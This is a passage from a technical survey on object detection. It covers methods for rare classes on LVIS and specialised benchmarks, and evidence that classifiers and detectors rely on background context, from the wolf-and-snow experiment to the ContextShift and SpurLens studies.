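The comparison used the current version of LVIS and a Mask R-CNN with the same backbone for each loss. The scores are average precision (AP) on object outlines.

| Loss | Sampling | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ordinary | 0.8 | 19.3 | 30.7 |
| Equalization | ordinary | 3.7 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| Seesaw | ordinary | 18.1 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
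| Cross-entropy | repeat-factor | 16.6 | 24.5 | 30.6 |
| Equalization | repeat-factor | 17.0 | 26.2 | 30.2 |
| Seesaw | repeat-factor | 20.6 | 27.3 | 31.1 |

Frequent classes lose at most half a point, and with Seesaw loss they gain slightly. Repetition and Seesaw loss each add more than 15 points on rare classes but only about 20 when combined, so they must largely correct the same problem. The table makes the ranking of losses look more certain than it is, because developers tend to report comparisons in which their own method does best. For example, *The Equalization Losses* reports a rare-class score of 17.7 for a newer version of equalization loss and 14.8 for Seesaw loss.

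One-stage detectors have both imbalances. *Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives each class its own $\gamma$, which is larger for classes whose scores are pushed down far more than up during training. It also increases the weight of those classes, since a larger $\gamma$ alone would shrink their loss. In a one-stage detector that already used repeat-factor sampling, AP rose from 14.3 to 20.2 on rare classes and fell from 32.7 to 32.4 on frequent ones. In a medium-sized YOLOX, a fast detector, AP rose more on rare classes, from 7.1 to 23.8, and went from 34.4 to 34.7 on frequent ones. On COCO, where classes are more balanced, the new loss made almost no difference.

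The number of examples in a class may not be the right basis for these corrections. In *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation (−0.17) between the number of objects in a class and its AP on Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes. They proposed giving more weight to classes whose objects look varied but cover little area in the images. Adding this weighting to Seesaw loss raised the average AP from 76.9 to 78.6. AP rose by 4.6 points for potted plants and fell by half a point for cats. The result shows that some classes are hard to detect for reasons other than scarcity, but it is weak evidence about rare classes because Pascal VOC has none in the LVIS sense.

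### Copying rare objects into other images

Repeat-factor sampling repeats whole images. If a photograph shows one unicycle and twenty people, each repetition also adds twenty people. *LVIS Challenge Track Technical Report 1st Place Solution* (2021) therefore also cuts out objects of rare classes and pastes them into other training images. The annotation moves with the object, so no new labeling is needed, but cutting an object out cleanly requires its outline, which many detection datasets lack.

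Pasting gives an object new surroundings and neighbours but does not change its pose, lighting or viewpoint. A detector trained on pasted copies of five unicycles may therefore still fail on a sixth that looks different. The team combined pasting with repeat-factor sampling and other changes, so its first place does not show how much pasting contributed. One of those changes joined four images into a mosaic, which makes objects smaller than they are in the test images. The team applied it with a probability of one half to limit this mismatch.

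### Searching recordings for rare cases

Only new images can show what other unicycles look like. A company with a fleet of cars may already have such images among its unlabelled recordings, but finding them is difficult. Engineers can train a simple classifier on the few known examples, or give an open-vocabulary detector the class name, and then send the highest-scoring images to annotators.

A search tool can be quite inaccurate and still save annotators most of the work of finding rare cases. Suppose the recordings show a million pedestrians, of whom 1,000 use wheelchairs. Annotators who look at random pedestrians will find about one wheelchair user per 1,000 people. If the tool flags half of the wheelchair users and 1 percent of everyone else, it returns 500 wheelchair users among about 10,500 people, or one in 21.

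The 500 people it misses are a greater concern. They are likely to look least like the known examples, such as someone partly hidden behind a parked car, and adding them to the training data would probably improve the detector most. Repeating the search with a detector trained on the first results finds some of them. Engineers can also look for frames in which two detectors disagree or an object briefly disappears, because neither check depends on resemblance to known examples. Examples found in any of these ways are better suited to training than to estimating a miss rate.

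### Pretraining on images and text

Progress from changes to the loss alone seems to have slowed. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) presents an overall AP of 24.5 on LVIS as a new record, although Li and colleagues reached 29.2 three years earlier. The large gains since then have come from pretraining on other data, such as captioned photographs from the web, where classes that are rare in LVIS may be common.

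One version of LVIS withholds the rare classes' boxes from training, which tests how far loosely labelled outside data can replace them. *LV-OSD* (2026) reports that the detector CORA+ scored 28.1 on the rare classes in this version. The best of Li and colleagues' detectors trained with those boxes and scored 24.0. The comparison is rough because the two detectors have different backbones and CORA+ also used ImageNet's photographs. It still suggests that large amounts of loosely labelled data can improve detection of rare classes more than a few carefully drawn boxes.

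As the previous section showed, the strongest open-vocabulary detectors no longer do worse on LVIS's rare classes than on its frequent ones. This holds even when they aren't given the right list of names. In a test in *VL-SAM-v3*, a vision-language model proposed names for what was in each image, and SAM 3 then looked for them. Together they scored 52.6 on rare classes and 49.9 overall. The main drawback is computing time rather than lower accuracy on frequent classes, since SAM 3 needs 1,203 queries to search an image for every LVIS class.

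### Objects that are rare on the web

LVIS consists of everyday photographs, and most of its rare classes are ordinary things that happen to appear in few COCO images, so it cannot show whether pretraining also helps with objects that are scarce on the web. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built the *Roboflow100-VL* benchmark to test this. They selected 100 datasets from Roboflow Universe, a site where people share annotated images, and left out those with common classes. The benchmark has 564 classes in 164,149 images, including X-rays, aerial photographs, and pictures of industrial defects and volleyball moves.

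Given only the class names, Grounding DINO scored 15.7 on average and 2.1 on the medical datasets. It scored 49.2 on ODinW-13, an older benchmark that also draws on Roboflow Universe but consists mostly of familiar objects. Grounding DINO also does poorly in other specialised fields. In *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025), it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.04 out of 1 for detecting cells.

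Another explanation for the low scores on Roboflow100-VL, besides scarcity on the web, is that some class names are not enough to identify the object. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose such classes, including the acronyms "DIP" and "MCP". A person who had never seen the dataset would also fail on these. If unclear names were the whole problem, better descriptions would solve it.

In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 of the 100 datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 when given only class names and 23.9 when also given written instructions and example images. They then had the model test its own description of each class on a few annotated images, review its mistakes and rewrite the description. With these rewritten descriptions and better confidence scores, Gemini reached 26.4, and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL rose from 11.9 to 21.6. Unclear names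 therefore explain part of the failure, but neither model scored above 4 on medical images. The tests date from March 2026 and do not cover later models.

Further training on a few annotated objects helps much more than describing them. The table shows average AP on all 100 datasets.

| Detector | Training on the target classes | AP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | none, class names only | 15.7 | Robicheaux and colleagues |
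| YOLOv8m | 10 objects per class | 21.1 | Robicheaux and colleagues |
| Grounding DINO | 10 objects per class | 33.3 | Robicheaux and colleagues |
| SAM 3 | 10 objects per class | 35.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| MM-Grounding-DINO, modified | 10 objects per class | 41.9 | Yu and colleagues |
| Grounding DINO | all training images | 62.3 | Robinson and colleagues |

With the same ten objects per class, Grounding DINO beats YOLOv8m by 12 points, which Robicheaux and colleagues attribute to its much larger pretraining. The best result with ten objects per class comes from Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*. They rearranged the last layers of a pretrained detector to run in parallel and averaged their outputs, which makes the detector less dependent on the peculiarities of a few examples. They also lowered the learning rate whenever progress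 on validation images stalled.

Ten examples help more with some objects than with others. On another benchmark, the score of Yu and colleagues' detector rose from 7.3 to 79.2 on insects and their relatives, but only from 1.2 to 28.4 on defects in steel surfaces. Insects have clear outlines and resemble many animals in ordinary photographs, but scratches and stains on steel have neither advantage.

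Pretraining has therefore made the number of examples in the developer's own dataset less important and the number in the pretraining data more important, but it has not solved the problem of rare objects in general. *OVOD-Agent* (2025) likewise describes classes that are scarce in training data as a typical weakness of open-vocabulary detectors. Annotated images still help with such classes, as Robinson and colleagues' score of 62.3 with full training shows.

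## How a model learns to use the background instead of the object

A detector can fail on a class with thousands of training examples if it has learned to rely on what usually surrounds the object. The National Academies give the example of a system that relied on snow to tell bears from dogs, but they cite no source for it. The system appears to have been a classifier, a model that labels a whole image without drawing boxes around objects. Nearly all the experiments in this section also used classifiers.

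### Bears, wolves and tanks

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether people notice when a model uses a bad cue. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

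The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier got a husky on snow and a wolf without snow wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the researchers' method for marking the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. Now only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. Seeing the pictures twice may have helped a little, but the change is large, so the experiment supports the use of explanations. It cannot show how often models pick up such cues by accident, because the researchers planted this one.

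Retellings tend to leave out that detail. In a University of California, Irvine (UCI) report on a talk by Singh, a student builds a wolf classifier that seems to work until it turns out to recognise snow. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post, swaps the animals, so the classifier associates snow with huskies. The bear example may be another version, since it also pairs a dog with a wild animal and links snow to the wild one. If so, the retelling has changed the species and presented a deliberate set-up as a discovery. But someone may also have built a bear classifier with this fault, and it is unclear from the National Academies' text which explanation is right.

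In an older story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it works perfectly until someone notices that all the tanks were photographed on cloudy days and the empty scenes on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, none with a traceable source. They differ on whose tanks these were and on whether the network had learned clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. The story probably began with a talk in the early 1960s, at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a network might only be distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones, though nobody seems to have confirmed this.

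Some cases are accidental. *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* describes a 2019 study of a commercial skin-cancer classifier. The purple marks that doctors often draw near suspicious spots strongly influenced its answers, and the classifier did far worse without them. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports a milder case that closely resembles the wolf experiment. A classifier trained on ImageNet separates Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes partly by grass and the tops of human heads, neither of which is related to breed.

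### The accuracy of a rule that uses only snow

Suppose that 95 percent of the bear photographs in a training set show snow, but only 5 percent of the dog photographs do. With equal numbers of each animal, a rule that answers "bear" whenever there is snow has an accuracy of

$$\tfrac12 P(\text{snow}\mid\text{bear})+\tfrac12 P(\text{no snow}\mid\text{dog})=\tfrac12(0.95)+\tfrac12(0.95)=95\%$$

Now take the rule to a place where only 20 percent of bears stand on snow, while the dogs are as before. Its accuracy becomes

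$$\tfrac12(0.20)+\tfrac12(0.95)=57.5\%$$

Guessing would give 50 percent. All the new mistakes are on bears: the rule now calls 80 percent of them dogs.

Snow is still a useful clue in the new place, where 80 percent of the animals on snow are bears. The absence of snow is now a weaker clue that an animal is a dog. In the training photographs, 95 percent of the animals without snow were dogs, but in the new place only 54 percent are.

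### Why training does not remove the cue

The training loss does not separate an object from its surroundings, so it does not push the network to discard a rule that is right 95 percent of the time. Training can at most add other features for the remaining 5 percent, and how well it does this depends partly on which features the network learns first.

Snow is easy to learn. It covers much of the picture and looks similar in every photograph, whereas bears vary in pose, size and viewpoint. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cite earlier research which found that the easier features a network learns at the start of training can harm its performance on new images. The gradients described earlier suggest how this happens. Each bear photograph pushes up the features that indicate a bear in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives to "bear". At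 the start, with $p$ at 0.5, 100 bear photographs together push with a strength of

$$100\times0.5=50$$

Once the network has learned the snow rule, it gives a probability of 0.95 to the 95 bears on snow and 0.05 to the other five. The total push is then

$$95\times0.05+5\times0.95=9.5$$

The training signal for learning what a bear looks like has fallen by about four fifths, and half of what remains comes from five photographs. A large network may simply memorise those five. It can then rely on snow with even more confidence, which weakens the signal further. If every bear had stood on snow and no dog had, as in the wolf experiment, the snow rule alone could bring the loss close to zero.

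A test set split off at random doesn't reveal the problem, because snow is just as good a cue there. The worse model can even score higher on it. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example with text, in which nobody had planted the cue. Their classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94.0 percent accuracy on test messages from the same collection, but with only 57.3 percent on websites about the two subjects. It relied on cues such as message headers and authors' names. A version trained without many of these cues scored 88.6 percent on the test messages and 69.0 percent on the websites.

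*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that such failures are less likely in modern networks than the tank story suggests. One reason is that a network trained on a thousand classes has to learn about the animals as well as the snow, because snow is enough to tell bears from dogs but not polar bears from Arctic foxes. Developers also randomly vary the brightness and colours of training images, which makes brightness a less useful cue. These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would use only snow, but it could still use snow along with the animal, and measurements show that this is common.

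### Polar bears on grass

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) reports a real case close to the bear example. CLIP is a type of model that learns from captioned images and classifies a new image by finding the class name that fits it best. The study's dataset, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of animals in common and less common surroundings, which CLIP models had to classify by choosing among 1,000 class names. One model recognised 97.6 percent of the polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent of those on grass. For vultures, the figures were 87.8 percent against the sky and 41.8 percent in trees.

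The bear percentages come from few photographs. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, counts 125 polar bears on snow and 109 among greenery, so chance alone could move the lower percentage by eight or nine points either way. More importantly, the researchers chose the "hard" backgrounds because CLIP tended to fail on them. This inflates the drop and allows the inclusion of photographs that are difficult for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

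Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimated how many of a CLIP model's errors the background causes. They hid one region of an image at a time and measured how much each region contributed to the model's answer. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered lay mainly outside the animal. The model got 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones wrong, but only 6.2 and 7.3 percent of these errors were background-driven. That is 2.0 percent of all the easy photographs and 3.4 percent of all the hard ones, a difference of 1.4 points out of a 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

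This count probably misses part of the effect, because the method detects backgrounds that point to a wrong answer but not the absence of a background that would have supported the right one. Suppose a model mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear. The image regions that influenced the prediction may all lie on the animal, so the error is counted as a confusion between similar classes. Yet the same model might have answered correctly if the bear had been on snow.

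Changing the background while keeping the object the same tests whether a model relies on the background. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings each, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular class. The editing may also have altered some of the objects, which would exaggerate the fall.

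*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. For two of the models, accuracy was still about 10 and 6 points lower on uncommon photographs than on common ones, so something other than the background must explain much of the gap. Models do rely on the background, but the drop in accuracy on unusual photographs is a poor measure of how much.

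Estimates suggest that reliance on the background causes a fairly small share of errors on ordinary test images. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 9.1 percent of one CLIP model's mistakes on ImageNet to the background. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 15 percent of the best models' mistakes on man-made objects to spurious correlations. It includes a mistake in this category if the wrong answer often appears together with the right one, as when a ski mask and mountains lead a model to report skis that are not there. Low figures are expected on ImageNet because its test images mostly show the same pairings of object and background as its training images.

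### Classifying from the background alone

In the standard early experiment on this subject, *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much information a background carries about an object's class. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and trained classifiers on images with the object removed. These classifiers reached 40 to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing. In some versions a black rectangle replaced the object, and its proportions may have hinted at the class, but covering the object with pieces of the background gave similar results.

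To test whether an ordinary classifier actually uses the background, Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. In one set, the new background came from an image of the same class as the object, and in another it came from a random class. Both sets contain the same signs of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the influence of the background. A ResNet-50, a common network of the time, scored 96.2 percent on the original images, 82.3 percent with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3 percent with random ones. The pasting therefore lowered accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, and the wrong background lowered it by another 6.0.

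In the models Xiao and colleagues tested, the difference was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine broad classes. They varied the number of classes and the number of images, and found no support for either as the explanation for the generally smaller difference in the ImageNet models, although having to separate many classes might be expected to force a network to learn more about the objects.

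They also report that the classifiers needed the background to get about 35 percent of the images right, meaning that they were right about the original image but wrong once the object stood on a random background. That figure is probably too high, because some of those errors must come from the pasting or from a misleading new background rather than from the loss of the old one. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they could find at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead. This is a worst-case result, since an object in use rarely appears against the worst background available.

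More accurate classifiers depended less on the background in these tests, but the CLIP results show that much larger training sets have not ended the dependence. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, found the same dependence in a newer network. Its accuracy was 97.3 percent on images from 15 ImageNet classes with strong ties to their backgrounds, but 81.3 percent on a set they had collected with unusual backgrounds.

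The same network did much worse when the training data tied every class to one kind of background. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) tests this with artificial pictures of dogs. Each breed appears in its own type of setting during training, and the settings change in the test. The network that Janouskova and colleagues trained on these pictures classified only 43.2 percent of the test images correctly. It reached 90.3 percent on a set of real dog photographs in which the background has no obvious link to the breed.

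### Small and off-centre objects

How far the background can mislead a model should depend on how clearly the model can see the object. A simple calculation shows why. Assume that, for animals of the same kind, appearance is independent of background. With equal numbers of bears and dogs, the odds that an animal is a bear are then

$$\frac{P(\text{bear})}{P(\text{dog})}=\frac{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{bear})}{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{dog})}\times\frac{P(\text{background}\mid\text{bear})}{P(\text{background}\mid\text{dog})}$$

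where the probabilities on the left are those after seeing the image. Take a bear on grass. In the training data, the lack of snow multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. In a sharp close-up, the animal may look 99 times more like a bear than a dog. The odds are then 99/19, about 5 to 1, and the model answers "bear" with a probability of 84 percent. If the bear is far away, its appearance may favour "bear" by only 9 to 1. The odds fall to 9/19, and the model answers "dog". It has made no error of reasoning, given its training data. A weak view of the object simply leaves the decision to the background.

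Fatima and colleagues tested how object size and position affect ImageNet classifiers. They cut out each object along its bounding box and filled the hole by computer. They pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto its own background or one from another image. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1 on ordinary photographs.

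| Object's share of the image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

When the background changes, accuracy falls by 29 percent of its original value for the largest objects in the centre and by 77 percent for the smallest. Position matters much less than size. For this network, moving a small object from the centre to the corner lowers accuracy by 6 points on its own background and by less than 2 on another. A network pretrained with CLIP was no more robust, and its accuracy on the smallest central objects fell from 44.8 to 7.2 percent when the background changed.

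Data augmentation randomly alters training images. Heavier augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy for the smallest objects from 8.7 to 13.2 percent when they were in the centre of another background, but lowered it from 7.0 to 4.5 percent when they were in the corner.

The test is harsh because an image that is fifteen sixteenths beach could fairly be called a picture of a beach. Photographs without pasted objects provide weaker evidence of the same effect. Fatima and colleagues erased the objects from ordinary ImageNet photographs and checked which classes a model could still identify. These tended to be classes whose objects are usually small and off-centre, though the correlation was weak. Photographers tend to put large subjects in the middle, so classifiers are trained on few images with other arrangements.

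### What carries over to detectors

These percentages do not apply directly to detectors. A classifier that has learned the snow rule can reach a low loss without locating a bear. A detector also has to draw the box, and snow gives no information about where the bear's edges are, so training forces the detector to learn something about the outlines of objects.

The class a detector assigns can depend on the background, because the features it uses to classify a candidate box also draw on pixels outside the box, and in detection transformers they can draw on the whole image. A detector could find the animal by its outline but use the snow to choose between "bear" and "dog". An unusual background can also lower the confidence score of a clearly visible bear so much that the detector discards it.

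Object size is another reason for caution. The smallest objects in the experiment by Fatima and colleagues fill a sixteenth of the image. In a COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, that is about 139 by 139 pixels, which COCO counts as large. Detectors routinely have to find much smaller objects, whose appearance offers less evidence, so the surroundings could matter more. But detectors also train on small objects, while ImageNet classifiers seldom do.

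### When context helps

Context often helps identify an object. Xiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people use it too, and a person can usually identify a blurred shape next to a keyboard on a desk as a mouse. According to Janouskova and colleagues, early object detection studies found that the surroundings are sometimes more informative than the object itself. They also describe an ImageNet experiment in which other researchers trained one classifier on the objects alone and another on the backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly classified nearly 75 percent of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

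Janouskova and colleagues therefore object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background a spurious correlation. They show two images that CLIP classified using a short list of class names. It labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" but recognised the car in the whole image. It recognised an apple in a tight crop but labelled the whole image "tennis ball". Their later paper, *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025), gives the example of a spectacled bear whose identifying face markings are partly hidden, where the setting makes the animal easier to recognise. In a photograph of a cheetah after a rare snowfall in South Africa, however, the background is misleading because snow suggests a snow leopard.

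Researchers disagree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in statistics, the term usually means that neither thing causes the other. By that standard, the link between snow and bears is spurious even where every bear lives on snow, because adding snow to a scene does not turn a dog into a bear. This is too strict for a detector, which needs to predict what is in an image, not what would happen if someone changed it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the term relative to the task. A model meant to identify water birds by their features must not rely on the water, but a model meant to sort birds by habitat should.

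The weight a detector learns to give the background is right only if the background is as strongly linked to the object in use as it was in training. For the distant bear on grass, the training figures divide the odds of a bear by 19 because there is no snow, and this outweighs the animal's appearance. In the place where only 20 percent of bears stand on snow, the correct factor is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. The odds are then 9 × 0.84, about 7.6 to 1, so the right answer is "bear", with a probability of 88 percent. A model could still use the background there, but would have to give it far less weight. Engineers can check whether the link has changed if they know how often each object appears in each setting, which they also need to know to judge whether a dataset is representative.

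Even a correlation that holds in deployment can be dangerous if errors in the exceptional cases cause serious harm. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, so a detector that lowers its confidence in anything person-shaped there will make fewer mistakes on average, but it will also be more likely to miss someone who has climbed out of a broken-down car. When the person is clearly visible, the context adds almost nothing, and the detector should report the person regardless. At a distance or at night, the context is more informative, and engineers have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to find the few people who are there.

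## Measuring and reducing reliance on context in detectors

Most of the evidence in the previous section comes from classifiers. To test detectors, researchers can paste an object onto a new background and check whether a detector still finds it. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) did this with five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26-M, RF-DETR-L, D-FINE-L and Deformable DETR, an early detection transformer. They started with 1,079 COCO photographs, each with one annotated object, such as a car, a dog or a chair. They cut each object out along its outline and pasted it onto 30 photographs from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They used only backgrounds in which a detector had found no objects, so any detection in the edited picture would normally be of the pasted object.

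### A score for how well an object fits a scene

The researchers chose the backgrounds to range from unlikely to typical for each object. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a scene occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,s)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(o,s)}{P(o)\,P(s)}}{-\log_2 P(o,s)}$$

$P(o)$ is the share of images that contain object $o$, $P(s)$ is the share that show scene $s$, and $P(o,s)$ is the share that contain $o$ and show $s$. If the object is as common in the scene as elsewhere, the fraction in the numerator is 1 and the score is 0. The denominator keeps the score between −1, for pairs that never occur together, and 1, for pairs that always occur together.

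Suppose 1 percent of images contain a pizza, 0.3 percent show a pizzeria, and 0.24 percent show a pizza in a pizzeria. If the two were independent, both would appear in 0.003 percent of images. The pair is 80 times as common as that, and the score is 6.32/8.70, or 0.73. In the actual data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

Zlotnikov and colleagues obtained the shares by running YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, on about 1.8 million Places365 images. If YOLO-World tends to miss pizzas in gardens, the score will understate how suitable gardens are for pizzas. Scores computed from the five tested detectors' own output correlated with the YOLO-World scores at 0.68 to 0.78, so the choice of detector matters somewhat. NPMI also doesn't measure whether the object has the right size, lighting or position for the scene.

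### More missed objects and fewer false alarms

All five detectors missed far more objects on the new backgrounds. The table shows changes relative to the original photographs, at a confidence threshold of 0.25. AP uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AP retained | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% |
| D-FINE-L | 87% | +152% | −33% |
| YOLO26-M | 93% | +159% | −48% |
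| RF-DETR-L | 78% | +184% | −53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% |

If misses rose by 227 percent, a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33. AP fell much less, partly because false alarms also fell. YOLO26-M kept 93 percent of its AP while missing more than twice as many objects, so someone who looked only at AP would hardly notice the problem. The drop in false alarms is less informative, because the researchers had screened the new backgrounds for objects, whereas ordinary COCO photographs contain many things a detector can mistake for objects.

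The direction of the change in missed objects is better established than its size. The averages in the table give equal weight to equal stretches of the NPMI scale. Most object-scene pairs lie near zero, so this gives extreme combinations a large influence. When the researchers ordered the backgrounds by a deliberately meaningless measure based on the spelling of the names, misses rose by 40 to 126 percent. When they used raw co-occurrence frequency, the average change ranged from −15 to +23 percent, and three of the detectors missed slightly fewer objects than on the originals. In a further test on photographs that could contain several objects, misses rose by 24 to 72 percent, but the other objects stayed in the picture and may have supplied some of the lost context.

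### Missing candidates

Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01 and checked whether any box overlapped each missed object with an IoU of at least 0.5, to find out whether the object had no candidate box or one with too little confidence. They sorted the object-background pairs into five equal groups by NPMI. The changes are again relative to the original photographs.

| NPMI | Objects with a candidate | Confidence of the best candidate |
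|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

On the least suitable backgrounds, more than a fifth of the objects that previously had a candidate lost it, while the confidence of the remaining candidates barely changed. The researchers conclude that the new context mainly prevents candidates from forming. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but many were still missed at 0.01.

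"Never formed" slightly overstates this result. A detector computes boxes for its whole grid or all its queries, and the test shows only that no box near the object reached a confidence of 0.01. The confidence column also leaves out every object whose candidate fell below that level, so it understates how much confidence dropped. Whether a box was missing or just scored below 0.01 matters little to someone using the detector, since a threshold low enough to recover these objects would also let through many false alarms.

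### Why accuracy peaked in the middle

Detectors did best near an NPMI of zero and worse on both very unlikely and very typical backgrounds, so a more typical context does not always help. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an unlikely scene offers no support for the object, while in a very typical scene a pasted object conflicts with the detailed patterns the detector has learned. For example, training photographs of buses on streets show them at a certain size, standing on the road and lit from above. A bus pasted at the wrong height is still on a street, but it matches none of those photographs.

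Poor editing could also have caused the misses, so the researchers repeated the test with five blending methods, from plain cutting and pasting to heavy smoothing of edges and brightness. The size of the effect varied, but the curves kept their shape. In another experiment, they moved an object to a different place in its own photograph, which also requires cutting and pasting, and misses rose by only 16 percent on average.

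They also tested 4,952 unedited COCO photographs. A classifier labeled the scene in each one, and the researchers sorted 36,335 objects into five groups by how typical their surroundings were, as measured by NPMI. Compared with the middle group, the detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least typical surroundings and 8 to 23 percent more in the most typical, so editing cannot be the only cause of the misses.

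The unedited photographs also cast doubt on the explanation for the typical end, because real objects already have the right size and lighting for their scenes. Other differences between the groups may be responsible. Cups and bottles have high scores in kitchens and dining rooms, and they are often small and partly hidden. Very common classes such as "person" always score fairly close to zero, because an object that appears almost everywhere cannot be much more common in one scene than in another. The middle group may therefore contain more of the classes that detectors have learned best. Comparing objects of the same class and size would help show whether these differences are responsible.

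### People, colours and other cues

Other objects can also serve as context. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained a classifier to name the objects in COCO photographs. It recognised tennis rackets in 86.6 percent of the photographs that also showed a person and in 41.2 percent of those that did not. Rackets without players may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as being half hidden in a bag. The researchers therefore also took photographs that showed both and covered the people, leaving the rackets in place. The classifier's answer about the racket changed in 63 percent of cases.

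A misleading cue can also be a feature of the object itself, such as its colour. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on images of buses and trucks in which 75, 80, 85 or 90 percent of the trucks were made white. As that share increased from 75 to 90 percent, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2 percent on test images with the same bias but fell by 21 percent on the original, unbiased test images. Some of that fall may be a rare-case effect, because the share of trucks in other colours dropped from 25 to 10 percent. Placing the trucks against new backgrounds would not remove this cue, because they would keep their colour.

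Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, have similar weaknesses. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 list things that often appear near each kind of object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. They used an open-vocabulary detector to find photographs with and without each cue, asked five models whether the object was present, and kept the cue that made the most difference. On COCO, the models recognised objects less often when the cue was absent. The drop ranged from 10.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5 to 20.4 for GPT-4o-mini, whose recognition rate fell from 88.0 to 67.6 percent.

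The cues also made models report objects that were not there. One model, for example, reported birds at empty bird feeders. Qwen3.5 made such errors in 6.8 percent of COCO photographs with the cue and 0.3 percent of those without it. For LLaVA-v1.6, the figures were 21.8 and 2.7 percent. *ContextShift* could hardly have revealed this kind of error, because it excluded backgrounds in which a detector had found anything.

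Choosing the strongest of many cues for each object exaggerates the gaps somewhat, though Hosseini and colleagues found the gaps were larger than randomly chosen images would produce. The newest of the five models, Qwen3.5, is a small model from February 2026, so the strongest current models may do better. Instructions did little to help, and when the researchers told Qwen2-VL which cue was misleading, its gap on a set of difficult ImageNet photographs grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points.

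### Finding the cue

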